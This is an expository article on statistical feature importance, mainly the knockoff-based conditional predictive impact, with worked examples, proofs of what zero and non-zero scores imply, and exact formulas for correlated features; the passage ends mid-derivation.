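# Conditional feature importance with knockoffs, and how it differs from permutation importance

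## How the two scores are computed

Feature importance scores measure how much a prediction model depends on each of its inputs. The inputs are called features (statisticians also call them variables, predictors or covariates), and the quantity to predict is called the outcome. For example, a model of house prices might use floor area, age and distance from the city centre as features. An importance score for age measures how much worse the predictions become without the information that age carries.

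Many such scores replace one feature's values with substitutes and measure how much the prediction errors grow, without refitting the model. Permutation importance, the best known of these scores, shuffles the feature's recorded values among the cases. In a model of house prices, for example, each house gets another house's age. Shuffling is meant to break the link between age and price, but it also breaks the link between age and the house's other features. *Testing Conditional Independence in Supervised Learning Algorithms* (Watson and Wright, 2019) proposed the conditional predictive impact (CPI), which instead replaces the feature with a "knockoff", a synthetic copy that keeps the feature's relation to the other features. An algorithm generates the knockoff without using the outcome.

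### Models, losses and test data

A learner is an algorithm that turns a sample of past cases into a model. Linear regression is a learner, and so is a random forest, which grows many decision trees on random parts of the data and pools their predictions. The model is the function f that the learner produces, and it stays fixed while the analyst replaces features. The same learner produces another f from a new sample, and that f may depend on different features.

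The loss L is the error on a single case. It is usually the squared error, (y − f(x))², for a numerical outcome y. For a yes-or-no outcome, it might be 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The risk of a model is its expected loss over the whole population, E[L(Y, f(X))], where X stands for all the features and Y for the outcome. The analyst estimates the risk by averaging the loss over test data held out from training. A flexible model can reproduce the noise in its training cases, and a feature that only helped it reproduce that noise would look useful if it were scored on those cases. Watson and Wright therefore require every loss in their score to come from a case outside the training data. However, Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, proved an error bound that makes it feasible to train and score on the same data if the class of candidate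 models is simple enough for the sample size.

Four test cases are enough to show how both scores are calculated. Suppose the trained model is f = x₁ + x₂ and the loss is squared error.

| Case | x₁ | x₂ | y | Prediction | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.5 | 2 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 3 | −1 | 0 | −1.5 | −1 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |

The average loss is 0.125. The two features tend to rise and fall together, with a correlation of about 0.67.

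### Permutation importance

Write Xⱼ for the feature of interest, X₋ⱼ for all the others, and X̃ⱼ for the substitute. Permutation importance, or PFI for permutation feature importance, is the rise in risk

PFIⱼ = E[L(Y, f(X̃ⱼ, X₋ⱼ))] − E[L(Y, f(X))],

where X̃ⱼ has the same distribution as Xⱼ taken by itself, but is independent of the other features and of the outcome. Shuffling a column of data is the practical way to get such a substitute.

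Breiman introduced permutation importance in *Random Forests* (2001) as a by-product of the forest algorithm. Each tree trains on a random sample of the cases and leaves some out. Breiman shuffled the values of one variable among these left-out cases, ran them down the tree, collected the votes of all the trees, and reported the percentage increase in the misclassification rate. His first example, a diabetes data set, showed that a variable with a higher score can add less to a forest's accuracy. Variable 2 scored far higher than the rest, followed by variable 8 and then variable 6. A forest with variable 2 alone had a test error of 29.7 per cent. Adding variable 6 reduced the error to 26.4 per cent, but adding variable 8 instead reduced it only to 29.4 per cent.

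Breiman's explanation was that variable 8 carries some of the same information as variable 2. He described the extreme case of two identical variables that both predict well. A forest picks each of them about equally often, so shuffling either one worsens its predictions by the same amount, even though the second variable adds nothing once the first is in the model. Shuffling therefore measures something closer to how much a given forest depends on a variable than how much that variable adds to the rest.

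Fisher and colleagues restated the idea for any fixed prediction model, not just forests, and called it "model reliance". They imagine drawing two cases independently from the population, and compute the model's expected loss when the feature of interest comes from one case and everything else, including the outcome, comes from the other. Model reliance is this "switched" loss divided by the ordinary loss. A value of 1 means that scrambling the feature doesn't change the expected loss, and a value of 2 means that it doubles the loss. The value can fall below 1, for instance when the model predicts higher outcomes as a feature increases although the feature actually lowers the outcome. Fisher and colleagues note that model reliance could equally be defined as the difference between the two losses, and this difference is exactly PFI.

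They also improved the estimate. A single random shuffle is only one of many possible shuffles, and it may leave some cases with their own value. Their estimator instead gives each case the value of every other case in turn and averages the loss over all the pairs. Case 1 above has an outcome of 2.5 and an x₂ of 1. The other three values of x₁ are 2, −1 and 0, which give predictions of 3, 0 and 1 and losses of 0.25, 6.25 and 2.25, a sum of 8.75. The sums for cases 2, 3 and 4 are 14, 20.75 and 6. The total is 49.5 over twelve pairs, an average of 4.125. Subtracting the original loss of 0.125 gives a PFI of 4.0, and dividing by it gives a model reliance of 33.

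Because the table is so small, the results of single shuffles vary widely around that figure. Swapping the x₁ values of cases 1 and 2, and those of cases 3 and 4, raises the loss by only 1.0, while reversing the whole column raises it by 6.0. Results vary less on real test sets, which are larger, but software for these scores still commonly averages over repeated shuffles to reduce the variation.

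### Conditional replacement

Reversing the order of the column gives case 3 x₁ = 2 with x₂ = 0, and case 2 x₁ = −1 with x₂ = 1. Neither pair resembles any in the table. Part of the 6.0 comes from evaluating the model at such points.

In *Conditional variable importance for random forests*, Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2008) explained the problem in terms of hypothesis testing. Shuffling a feature leaves the joint distribution of the data unchanged only if the feature is jointly independent of the outcome and the other features. A positive score can therefore arise because the feature is related to the outcome or because it is related to the other features, and the analyst is usually not interested in the second relationship. In their example, hospitals that treat many serious cases have both more complications after surgery and higher mortality. This makes the complication rate look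 like a good predictor of mortality, but the association disappears among patients of similar severity, so the complication rate adds little or nothing once severity is known.

A feature is conditionally independent of the outcome if it adds no information about the outcome once the other features are known. To measure departures from conditional independence, Strobl and colleagues shuffle the feature only within groups of cases that have similar values on the other features. The groups have to be approximate because few cases have identical values on several continuous features. For each tree in the forest, the method collects the cut-points at which the tree splits the other features, extends each cut across the whole feature space to form a grid, and shuffles the feature within each cell. The analyst may condition on all the other features or only on those that correlate noticeably with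 the feature being shuffled. Strobl and colleagues used a correlation threshold of 0.2 in their simulations.

The grid restricts the method to trees, but the principle is general. In *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference*, Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues (2024) write permutation importance (PFI) and conditional feature importance (CFI) as the same difference of risks given above, with different rules for choosing the substitute. For CFI, the substitute X̃ⱼ is newly drawn from the distribution of Xⱼ given the values of X₋ⱼ, without reference to the outcome. In the house-price example, a large house near the centre would get an age typical of large houses near the centre. If the features are independent of one another, conditioning on X₋ⱼ doesn't change the distribution of Xⱼ, so CFI equals PFI.

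Computing CFI requires knowing or estimating how each feature depends on the others, whereas shuffling a feature does not. Several procedures, called samplers, can produce the draws. The R package *xplainfi* (Burk, Ewald and colleagues, 2026) offers a fast sampler that assumes the features follow a multivariate normal distribution and works only with continuous features, as well as slower tree-based samplers that also handle categorical features.

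### Knockoffs

Knockoffs came from a different problem, that of selecting variables. A geneticist may have thousands of candidates and want a list of those that matter, with some assurance about how many entries are false. The usual assurance is a limit on the false discovery rate, the expected share of false entries in the list. With a limit of 10 per cent, a list of 100 variables should contain at most about 10 false ones.

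Barber and Candès (2014), in *Controlling the false discovery rate via knockoffs*, achieved this for linear regression by making a copy of every feature to serve as a control. The copies correlate with one another as the originals do, and each copy correlates with the other originals as its own original does. The analyst fits a lasso (a linear regression whose penalty keeps many coefficients at zero) to originals and copies together, relaxes the penalty step by step, and records which member of each pair enters the model first. A feature with no effect is as likely to enter after its copy as before it, so the analyst can use the number of copies that enter early, ahead of their originals, to estimate how many originals with no effect entered early by chance. The analyst then uses that estimate to set the cut-off for the list.

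The guarantee held only for linear models with normally distributed noise and at least as many observations as features. Candès, Fan and colleagues (2016) removed these restrictions in *Panning for Gold*. The outcome may now depend on the features in any way, and there may be more features than observations, but the analyst must know the joint distribution of the features. They argue that this is often a better trade-off, for example in genetics, where researchers understand the variation in the genome much better than they understand the disease.

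Their definition has two conditions, and the CPI takes it over unchanged. Knockoffs of the features X₁, …, Xₚ are new variables X̃₁, …, X̃ₚ such that swapping any set of features with their copies leaves the joint distribution of all 2p variables as it was. With three features, and a swap of the second and third, this means that

(X₁, X̃₂, X̃₃, X̃₁, X₂, X₃) has the same distribution as (X₁, X₂, X₃, X̃₁, X̃₂, X̃₃).

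The same must hold for swapping every other set of features with their knockoffs, such as the first feature alone or the first and third. The knockoffs must also be independent of the outcome given the original features. Any procedure that generates them without using the outcome satisfies this condition.

If only the first feature is swapped with its copy, the first three entries become (X̃₁, X₂, X₃), which has the same distribution as (X₁, X₂, X₃). The CPI needs this property because it means the copy relates to the other features exactly as the original does. The copy also contains no information about the outcome beyond what the features provide.

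A fresh draw of one feature given the others also fits in this way, but drawing every feature separately like this does not produce valid knockoffs when features are correlated. Suppose X₁ and X₂ are standard normal variables with correlation ρ. The separate draws are X̃₁ = ρX₂ plus noise and X̃₂ = ρX₁ plus independent noise, so the correlation between the two copies is ρ · ρ · ρ = ρ³. For ρ = 0.8 that is 0.51, but swapping both features with their copies requires the copies to correlate at 0.8, like the originals.

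Candès and colleagues give a sequential method for constructing valid knockoffs. It draws the copies one at a time, each X̃ⱼ from the distribution of Xⱼ given the other original features and the copies already drawn. These distributions soon become hard to compute, but normally distributed features have a direct formula. The formula fixes every correlation among originals and copies except the correlation between each feature and its own copy, which the analyst can choose within limits. A lower correlation is better because a copy that hardly differs from the original makes a poor control. An exact duplicate of the data satisfies both conditions of the definition but is useless. When the features are not normal, a common shortcut is to match only their means and covariances. Watson and Wright used these "second-order" knockoffs in their simulations.

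### The conditional predictive impact

Watson and Wright criticized the original knockoff procedure for three reasons. It needs a learner that supplies an importance score for each feature, it needs many features before it can reliably detect the true ones, and it gives no confidence interval for any single feature. They kept the knockoffs but compared losses instead of the importance scores of originals and copies.

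Let S be the feature or group of features under study, and R the remaining features. The computation runs as follows.

1. Train the learner on the original data to obtain the model f.
2. Generate knockoffs for the features in S with a sampler, without using the outcome.
3. For each test case i, compute two losses with the same f: the loss Lᵢ on the original features, and the loss L̃ᵢ after the knockoffs have taken the place of the features in S. The features in R and the outcome stay as they are.
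4. Take the difference Δᵢ = L̃ᵢ − Lᵢ for each case and average the differences over the n test cases: CPI = (Δ₁ + … + Δₙ) / n.

The average estimates E[Δ], the increase in risk when knockoffs replace S. Each case has a pair of losses, so a standard paired test can be used to check whether the average exceeds zero by more than chance would explain. The method works with any learner and any loss that can be computed for each case.

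The older procedure trains the learner on the original features and their knockoffs together, which doubles the number of columns. The CPI trains it on the originals only and uses the knockoffs at prediction time, so it measures importance in the model that the analyst already has. Measuring the importance of a group of features requires no extra training either, because the CPI replaces them all with their knockoffs at once.

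For the four test cases, suppose that a sampler has produced 0, 2.5, −0.5 and −1 as the knockoffs of x₁.

| Case | x₁ | Knockoff | Prediction with knockoff | y | New loss | Old loss | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2.5 | 2.25 | 0.25 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 3 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 3 | −1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0 | −1 | −2 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

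The differences add up to 4 across the four cases, so the CPI of x₁ is 1.0. Its permutation importance for the same model and cases is 4.0. Four cases are too few to show whether a sampler meets the swap condition, but the knockoff values correlate with x₂ at about 0.73, close to the 0.67 for x₁ itself, as knockoffs should.

Let e be the model's original error on a case, y − f(x), and let d be the original value of x₁ minus its substitute. Since f adds x₁ with a weight of 1, the new error is e + d, and the difference in loss is (e + d)² − e² = d² + 2ed. In case 1, e is 0.5 and d is 1, so the difference is 1 + 1 = 2. The two scores differ because the score grows with the square of the distance between the original value and the substitute, and a knockoff, which has to fit beside x₂, is usually closer to the original than a value from a random other case. How close it is depends on the type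 of conditional substitute, so the CPI and CFI of one model can differ in size. The term 2ed can be negative, so a single case may show a smaller loss with the knockoff than with the true value, and only the average over cases is meaningful.

Two measures share the abbreviation "CPI". Debeer and Strobl (2020), in *Conditional permutation importance revisited*, use it for conditional permutation importance, which Strobl and colleagues devised for random forests and which shuffles a feature's values within groups. That measure does not use knockoffs, and results about one CPI cannot be assumed to hold for the other.

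### Model, learner or best possible predictor

The score of 1.0 for x₁ describes only the function x₁ + x₂, which may not be what the analyst wanted to know about. Burk and colleagues distinguish three possible targets. The first is the fitted model, as when a bank wants to know what its present credit-scoring formula depends on. The second is the learner, meaning how much models of this kind depend on the feature when the training data vary. The third is the best possible predictor, the function one would use to minimize risk if one knew the population perfectly. Under squared error, that function is the mean of the outcome for each combination of feature values, which is a property of the world rather than of any piece of software.

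One test set is enough to compute importance for the fitted model. For the learner, the analyst must train many models on different samples and combine their scores. The best possible predictor is never available, so the analyst has to approximate it with the strongest learner at hand, perhaps an automatic search over many kinds of model, and the approximation may not be close.

Some scores address the learner by construction. Leave-one-covariate-out, or LOCO, trains the learner a second time without the feature:

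LOCOⱼ = E[L(Y, f₋ⱼ(X₋ⱼ))] − E[L(Y, f(X))],

where f₋ⱼ is the new model. If floor area and number of rooms carry much the same information, a model trained without floor area will put more weight on rooms, and LOCO will be small even though the original model depended heavily on floor area. Fisher and colleagues call this quantity "algorithm reliance" for that reason. It compares two models, they point out, and so does not measure how much either of them relies on the feature. Their own remedy for the narrowness of a single model is to report the lowest and highest model reliance among all the models in a class that predict nearly as well as a chosen reference model.

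It is not obvious whether the CPI describes a fitted model, the learner that produced it, or the population. Watson and Wright introduce it as a relative of algorithm reliance and LOCO, and intend it to test conditional independence, which is a property of the population. Yet both losses in every Δᵢ come from the same f, with no retraining, and Burk and colleagues accordingly describe the CPI as a method for a fixed model and a test set. Their package also allows cross-validation, which splits the data into several parts and uses each part once to test a model trained on the others. The average then combines results from several models and comes closer to describing the learner. With a single fitted model, any conclusion about the learner or the population depends on a further assumption about how well that model represents them.

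## Proofs: what a zero or non-zero score implies about the data

If the knockoffs are exact, a non-zero CPI means that the feature and the outcome are dependent in the population given the other features, even when the model predicts badly. We cannot draw that conclusion from a non-zero PFI, and we can conclude very little from a zero on either score alone.

### Two null hypotheses

Each score has a null hypothesis, a statement about the data under which the score must be zero. Watson and Wright set the two side by side. With ⊥ for "is independent of" and a vertical bar for "given", they are

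PFI: Xⱼ ⊥ (Y, X₋ⱼ)

CPI: Xⱼ ⊥ Y | X₋ⱼ.

For PFI, the feature is independent of the outcome and the other features jointly, while for CPI, it is independent of the outcome given the other features, which is the definition of a null feature. A null feature may still depend on the outcome when considered by itself, like the complication rate in the hospital example.

The permutation hypothesis is stricter than the conditional one and implies it, because a feature that is unrelated to everything else is also unrelated to the outcome given the other features. The conditional hypothesis does not imply the permutation one, because a correlation with just one other feature violates the permutation hypothesis. Floor area and number of rooms are correlated in almost any housing data, so both features violate it whatever their relation to price. *Relative Feature Importance* (König, Molnar and colleagues,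 2020) identifies exactly two possible causes of a non-zero PFI, which can occur together: the feature depends on the outcome, or it depends on the other features given the outcome.

Candès and colleagues show that in generalized linear models, such as linear and logistic regression, a feature is null exactly when its true coefficient is zero, provided that no feature is perfectly predictable from the others. Without this condition, a null feature can have a non-zero coefficient. For example, suppose X₂ is 1 whenever X₁ is positive and 0 otherwise, and a logistic model gives both a coefficient of 1. X₂ is still null, because X₁ determines its value.

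In their more extreme case, X₃ = X₁ − X₂ and the outcome depends on X₁ + X₂. Any two of the three features determine the third, so all three are null, although together they predict the outcome. Adding even a little independent noise to X₃ makes X₁ and X₂ relevant and leaves only X₃ null.

### Why a null feature scores exactly zero

Let feature j be null and let X̃ⱼ be its knockoff. The proof shows that (X̃ⱼ, X₋ⱼ, Y) has the same joint distribution as the original data, (Xⱼ, X₋ⱼ, Y).

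1. By the swap condition, (X̃ⱼ, X₋ⱼ) has the same distribution as (Xⱼ, X₋ⱼ). Call its density p(xⱼ, x₋ⱼ).
2. The knockoff tells nothing about Y beyond what the original features tell. Because feature j is null, Xⱼ tells nothing beyond X₋ⱼ. The distribution of Y given Xⱼ, X̃ⱼ and X₋ⱼ is therefore just p(y | x₋ⱼ).
3. Both sets of data then have the joint density p(xⱼ, x₋ⱼ) · p(y | x₋ⱼ).
4. The model f and the loss L are fixed functions. Applied to data with the same distribution, they give the same expected loss, so the difference is zero.

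Candès and colleagues proved that the distributions are equal, both for knockoffs and for fresh conditional draws. König and colleagues give the last step, from equal distributions to equal risks, as a proposition. The result therefore holds for both CFI and the CPI.

The argument holds however well or badly f predicts, even if f relies heavily on the null feature. It also holds for any loss function, as long as the expected loss is finite.

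To illustrate the argument with the hospital example, suppose that half of 1,000 surgical patients are severely ill. Complications occur in 40 per cent of the severely ill and 10 per cent of the others, and the death rates are 20 and 2 per cent. Within each group, complications and deaths are unrelated. The expected number of severely ill patients who have a complication and die is therefore 500 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 40. Drawing new complications at each group's own rate keeps this number at 40 and also preserves the expected frequency of every other combination of severity, complication and death. Shuffling complications among all the patients gives both groups the overall rate of 25 per cent, which lowers the expected number to 25. The shuffled records therefore represent a different population, and a model's risk may change for that reason alone.

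The same four steps work for a group of features S if we replace Xⱼ with X_S and X₋ⱼ with the remaining features. A non-zero CPI for a group means that the group as a whole carries information that the remaining features lack, but it does not identify which members of the group carry it.

Candès and colleagues proved that swapping any group of individually null features with their knockoffs does not change the joint distribution, so the CPI of the group is also zero. When X₃ = X₁ − X₂, each feature is determined by the other two, so the swap condition forces every knockoff to equal its original. The CPI of all three features together is then zero, even though they predict the outcome.

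### What a non-zero score establishes

If every null feature has a CPI of zero, then a feature with a non-zero CPI is not null, which means it is conditionally dependent. This inference requires no assumption about the learner, the loss or the form of the relationship, but it does require three other things.

The first is an exact sampler. If the knockoffs relate differently to the other features than the original did, step 1 fails, and the model may do worse only because the combinations of features are unfamiliar. In *Conditional Feature Importance revisited*, Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion (2025) prove that the CFI of a null feature tends to zero if either the sampler approaches the true conditional distribution or the model's predictions stop depending on null features as the training data grow. A good model can therefore make up for a bad sampler, a property they call double robustness.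 The sampler condition also requires a continuous model and a bounded, continuous loss.

The inference also needs test data not used in training, because the proof treats f as fixed before the test cases are drawn. The inference is about the population value of the score, which a finite test set only estimates, so the analyst still needs the paired test.

The proof does not depend on the sign of the score. For example, if X₁ is a single standard normal feature, Y = X₁ and the model is f = −x₁, then the expected squared error is E[(2X₁)²] = 4. Replacing the model's input with an independent copy of X₁ lowers the error to 2, so the score is −2 even though the feature is not null. Watson and Wright's test, however, is one-sided. Its null hypothesis is that the model does no better with the original features than with the knockoffs, so a negative score cannot refute it.

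### Why permutation importance lacks this property

Ewald and colleagues prove with a counterexample that PFI can be positive for a feature unrelated to the outcome. Let Y and X₁ be independent standard normal variables, let X₂ = X₁, and let the model be f = x₁ − x₂. The two features cancel, so the model always predicts 0 and its expected squared error is E[Y²] = 1. Shuffling replaces X₁ with an independent copy X̃₁, which no longer cancels X₂. The error becomes Y − X̃₁ + X₂, a sum of three independent terms with variance 1 each, so the expected squared error rises to 3 and the PFI of X₁ is 2.

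CFI draws the substitute for X₁ from the distribution of X₁ given X₂. Since X₂ determines X₁ completely, the draw equals the original value, the model still predicts 0, and CFI is 0. A knockoff must equal the original for the same reason, so CPI is also 0. In König and colleagues' split, X₁ is independent of the outcome but not of X₂, and PFI reflects the dependence between the features.

Training can unintentionally produce something close to this model. Ewald and colleagues simulated 10,000 cases with five features. X₁ and X₂ were unrelated to the outcome, and X₂ was a copy of X₁ with slight noise. They fitted a linear model with interactions to 70 per cent of the cases. The model explained 99.7 per cent of the variance in the test data and contained the term 0.36x₁ − 0.36x₂. Because x₁ and x₂ differ by only about 0.001, the term barely affects predictions on real cases, and removing it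 would have barely improved the fit. When x₁ is shuffled, this term alone adds about 0.36² × 2 = 0.26 to the squared error, roughly 25 times the model's entire test error of 0.0103, so PFI rated both features as relevant.

Even when the features are independent of one another, PFI can be non-zero for a feature that is, by itself, independent of the outcome. Ewald and colleagues' second counterexample shows this with the exclusive-or function. X₁ and X₂ are independent fair coin tosses, recorded as 0 or 1, and Y is 1 if exactly one of them is 1. Knowing X₁ alone leaves the chance of Y = 1 at one half, so X₁ is independent of Y. A model that computes the function perfectly is wrong half the time once X₁ is shuffled. With a loss of 1 for each wrong answer, PFI is 0.5. With cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome, PFI is infinite,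 because the model gives a probability of zero to outcomes that then occur.

Here X₁ and X₂ together determine Y, so X₁ is not null. Because the features are independent, CFI equals PFI, and both are positive. In the example with copies, PFI is also positive, but X₁ is unrelated to the outcome with or without the other feature. A positive PFI alone therefore doesn't show whether X₁ is null.

A non-zero PFI does imply that the feature and the outcome are dependent if we also assume that the feature is independent of the other features given the outcome. The exclusive-or example violates this assumption, since X₁ determines X₂ when Y = 1. Ewald and colleagues consider such independence assumptions unrealistic in most applications.

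### What a zero leaves open

Under either measure, a feature can score zero without being null. The simplest reason is that the model may ignore it. König and colleagues prove that if the predictions do not change with the feature, every kind of replacement gives a score of zero. A model might ignore an informative feature because it had too little training data or because the learner cannot represent the relationship. For example, if Y = X₁² and X₁ is symmetric around zero, the best straight line through the data is flat, so X₁ scores zero in a linear model although it determines Y.

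A better model doesn't always help, because using the feature may not reduce the loss. Suppose the mean of the outcome is X₂ and X₁ affects only how widely the outcome varies around that mean. The best possible model under squared error is then f = x₂. Ewald and colleagues use this case to show that no replacement method can detect X₁ in that model, although the outcome depends on X₁ both by itself and given X₂.

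In *Predictive Independence Testing, Predictive Conditional Independence Testing, and Predictive Graphical Modelling*, Burkart and Király (2017) explain this by pairing each loss with the summary of the outcome that minimizes it, such as the mean for squared error and the median for absolute error. The best model predicts that summary for each combination of feature values, so a feature that changes the outcome's distribution but not the summary cannot reduce the risk. They prove that neither squared nor absolute error can detect every dependence when the outcome is a number, but the full family of quantile losses can. Each quantile loss is minimized by the value below which a given share of outcomes falls, such as 10 or 50 per cent. If a feature does not improve the best prediction of any quantile, it is independent of the outcome, and the same holds given other features.

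For an outcome with a few categories, a single loss is enough if the model predicts probabilities. Burkart and Király prove this for cross-entropy and for the Brier loss, a squared error on the predicted probabilities. For example, a yes-or-no outcome might depend on one feature, a fair coin toss that moves the chance of a yes from 60 to 90 per cent. If the loss counts wrong answers, the best model always predicts yes, and the feature scores zero. If the loss on the same data is the squared gap between the predicted probability and the 0 or 1 that occurs, the best model predicts 0.6 or 0.9, depending on the toss. A fresh draw of the feature makes it predict the wrong one half the time, so the score is 0.5 × 0.3² = 0.045. Under cross-entropy the score is about 0.13.

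Watson and Wright accept this limitation and defend it. They test whether the feature improves the model's predictions under the chosen loss, and they acknowledge that this may be a weaker null hypothesis than conditional independence. They argue that the loss should express what the analyst cares about. An analyst who only wants a small squared error on new cases does not need a feature that leaves that error unchanged, even if the feature carries information about the outcome's variance or skewness. If the analyst needs accurate confidence intervals, the loss should be based on likelihood, which depends on the whole predicted distribution.

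The defence works well for choosing the inputs of a prediction model, but it is weaker for discovering causal structure, another use that Watson and Wright propose. The algorithms they have in mind start with every pair of variables connected and remove a connection when a test finds no conditional dependence. With squared error, such an algorithm could remove the connection between the outcome and a variable that affects only the outcome's spread. König and colleagues conclude that without further assumptions the procedure is not a test of conditional independence. Their conclusion is right for scores of zero, but given an exact sampler, a population score above zero still implies conditional dependence.

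### When a zero is informative

Ewald and colleagues show that under cross-entropy a zero CFI does imply conditional independence, provided that the model is optimal. An optimal model predicts the true probabilities p(y | x), so that

CFIⱼ = E[log p(Y | Xⱼ, X₋ⱼ) − log p(Y | X̃ⱼ, X₋ⱼ)].

This is an average Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures the difference between two probability distributions. It is never negative and is zero only if they are identical. A zero CFI therefore means that the prediction is the same with the original value as with the substitute, except in cases of probability zero. Given the other features, the substitute is drawn independently of the original, so the average compares all the values that the feature can take alongside the same X₋ⱼ. If the predictions never differ, the distribution of Y does not vary with the feature once X₋ⱼ is fixed, and the feature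 is null. This argument requires that independence. Some valid knockoffs depend too closely on their originals, and with them the CFI can be zero even when the feature is not null.

The model must be loss-optimal, but Ewald and colleagues call it virtually impossible to construct such a model with certainty. In practice, a score near zero under cross-entropy is some evidence that a feature is null if the model is strong, but hardly any if the model is weak.

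LOCO needs optimal models even to justify inferring from a non-zero score that a feature is not null. Suppose that X₂ is standard normal, that X₁ and Y both equal X₂², and that the learner is linear regression. X₁ is null, because X₂ determines it. The full model predicts perfectly with f = x₁. Without X₁, the learner can only fit a flat line, even though X₂ determines Y, and the expected squared error rises from 0 to 2, the variance of X₂². LOCO is therefore 2 for a null feature, whereas its CFI is 0. Reyero Lobo and colleagues show more generally that, under squared error, the expected LOCO score of a null feature is the refitted model's error in estimating the true mean minus the original model's error. The learner fits the two models separately, on different sets of features, so there is no reason for these errors to cancel.

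The table adapts Ewald and colleagues' summary. All its entries refer to population values, and the CFI entries assume an exact sampler.

| Score | Further conditions | Implication |
|---|---|---|
| PFI not zero | None | The feature depends on the outcome and the other features jointly |
| PFI not zero | Feature independent of the other features given the outcome | Feature and outcome are dependent |
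| PFI zero | Model optimal under cross-entropy; feature independent of the others, both overall and given the outcome | Feature and outcome are independent |
| CFI or CPI not zero | None | Feature and outcome are dependent given the other features |
| CFI zero | Model optimal under cross-entropy | The feature is null |
| LOCO not zero | Full and refitted models both optimal, under squared error or cross-entropy | Feature and outcome are dependent given the other features |
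| LOCO zero | Full and refitted models both optimal under cross-entropy | The feature is null |

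## Exact calculations: how large the scores are when features are correlated

The proofs show when a score must be zero, but ranking features also requires knowing what determines a score's size. In a linear model with normally distributed features, every score has a short exact formula. If two features have a correlation of 0.99, permutation importance can be a hundred times as large as LOCO for the same feature. Two analysts can also get CPIs that differ by a factor of fifty, even if both use exact knockoffs.

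### Two correlated features

Let X₁ and X₂ be standard normal features with correlation r. The outcome is Y = b₁X₁ + b₂X₂ + ε, where the noise ε has mean 0 and is independent of the features. The model has the true coefficients, f = b₁x₁ + b₂x₂, and the loss is squared error.

With the original data, the model's error is ε. With a substitute for X₁, the error is ε + b₁(X₁ − X̃₁). The sampler does not use the outcome, so ε is independent of the second term and their product averages to zero. The rise in risk is therefore

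b₁² E[(X₁ − X̃₁)²] = 2b₁²(1 − Cov(X₁, X̃₁)),

because the original and the substitute both have mean 0 and variance 1. PFI, CFI and CPI differ only in the covariance between the two.

A shuffled value has no relation to the original, so the covariance is 0 and

PFI = 2b₁².

For CFI, split the feature into the part that X₂ predicts and the rest: X₁ = rX₂ + U, where U is independent of X₂ and has variance 1 − r². A fresh conditional draw keeps rX₂ and replaces U with an independent value from the same distribution. The original and the draw share only rX₂, so their covariance is r² and

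CFI = 2b₁²(1 − r²).

For a knockoff, write the covariance with the original as 1 − s. Then

CPI = 2b₁²s.

LOCO removes X₁ and refits. The best prediction of X₁ from X₂ is rX₂, so the new model gives X₂ the coefficient b₂ + b₁r. Its error is ε + b₁U, and

LOCO = b₁²(1 − r²).

Calculating a value for the CPI requires choosing s. Candès and colleagues describe an "equicorrelated" construction, which gives every feature the same correlation with its own knockoff, the smallest nonnegative value possible. For features with variance 1, it sets s to the smaller of 1 and twice the smallest eigenvalue of the correlation matrix. With two positively correlated features, the smallest eigenvalue is 1 − r, so s = min(1, 2(1 − r)). The table gives the scores of X₁ for b₁ = 1.

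| r | s | PFI | CFI | CPI | LOCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 2 | 0.75 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 2 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.19 |
| 0.99 | 0.02 | 2 | 0.040 | 0.040 | 0.020 |

At r = 0.99, X₂ accounts for 98 per cent of the variance of X₁, so X₁ adds little information and the conditional scores almost vanish. PFI stays at 2 because it depends only on the coefficient and the feature's variance. In *Please Stop Permuting Features*, Hooker and Mentch (2019) show that for a linear model fitted by least squares, the average PFI over all shuffles of the training data is exactly twice the squared coefficient times the feature's sample variance. Their proof does not require the true relationship to be linear.

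The conditional formula is also fairly accurate when the features are not quite normal. In *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) test ten features that are uniform between 0 and 1. Such a feature has variance 1/12, so with a coefficient of 1 and no correlation its score is 2/12, or 0.1667. They give the first two features a correlation of 0.9 on the normal scale and compute a conditional score of 0.0332 for each. The formula for normal features gives 0.1667 × (1 − 0.81) = 0.0317.

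### Why exact knockoffs can give different scores

At r = 0.5, the CPI is 2 and the CFI is 1.5, even though both replace X₁ with a substitute that has the same relationship to X₂. The scores can differ because the swap condition doesn't determine how strongly X̃₁ correlates with X₁.

Candès and colleagues' formula for normal features makes this freedom explicit. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the features, the knockoffs also have covariance matrix Σ, and the covariances between originals and knockoffs are Σ − diag(s), where diag(s) is a diagonal matrix with one value of s for each feature. Any non-negative values will do as long as 2Σ − diag(s) has no negative eigenvalue. Given the originals (written as a row), the sampler then draws the knockoffs from a normal distribution with

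mean X − XΣ⁻¹diag(s) and covariance 2diag(s) − diag(s)Σ⁻¹diag(s).

For two features with r = 0.5 and s = 1, this gives

X̃₁ = (2X₂ − X₁)/3 + noise with variance 2/3,

whereas a fresh conditional draw is

X₂/2 + noise with variance 3/4.

Like X₁, its knockoff has variance 1 and a correlation of 0.5 with X₂. But at any given value of X₂, the knockoff tends to fall as X₁ rises. It therefore lies further from X₁, on average, than a fresh draw from the distribution of X₁ given X₂ would, which raises the score.

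To see how much room this leaves, let c be the correlation between X₁ and its knockoff once X₂ is fixed. The CPI is then

CPI = 2b₁²(1 − r²)(1 − c).

If the replacement is a fresh draw, c = 0 and the formula reduces to CFI; if it is an exact duplicate of the feature, c = 1 and the score is zero. At c = −1 the score is twice CFI, the largest value possible. In the table, c is −1/3 at r = 0.5 but only about −0.05 at r = 0.9, so the two scores are nearly equal in the lower rows. With two positively correlated features and equicorrelated knockoffs, the CPI never exceeds CFI by more than a third.

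A third feature removes this reassurance. Keep r = 0.99 for the first two features and add X₃, a standard normal feature that is independent of both and also has a coefficient of 1. The smallest eigenvalue of the correlation matrix is still 0.01, so the equicorrelated construction sets s = 0.02 for all three features. The knockoff of X₃ is then

X̃₃ = 0.98X₃ + noise with variance 0.0396,

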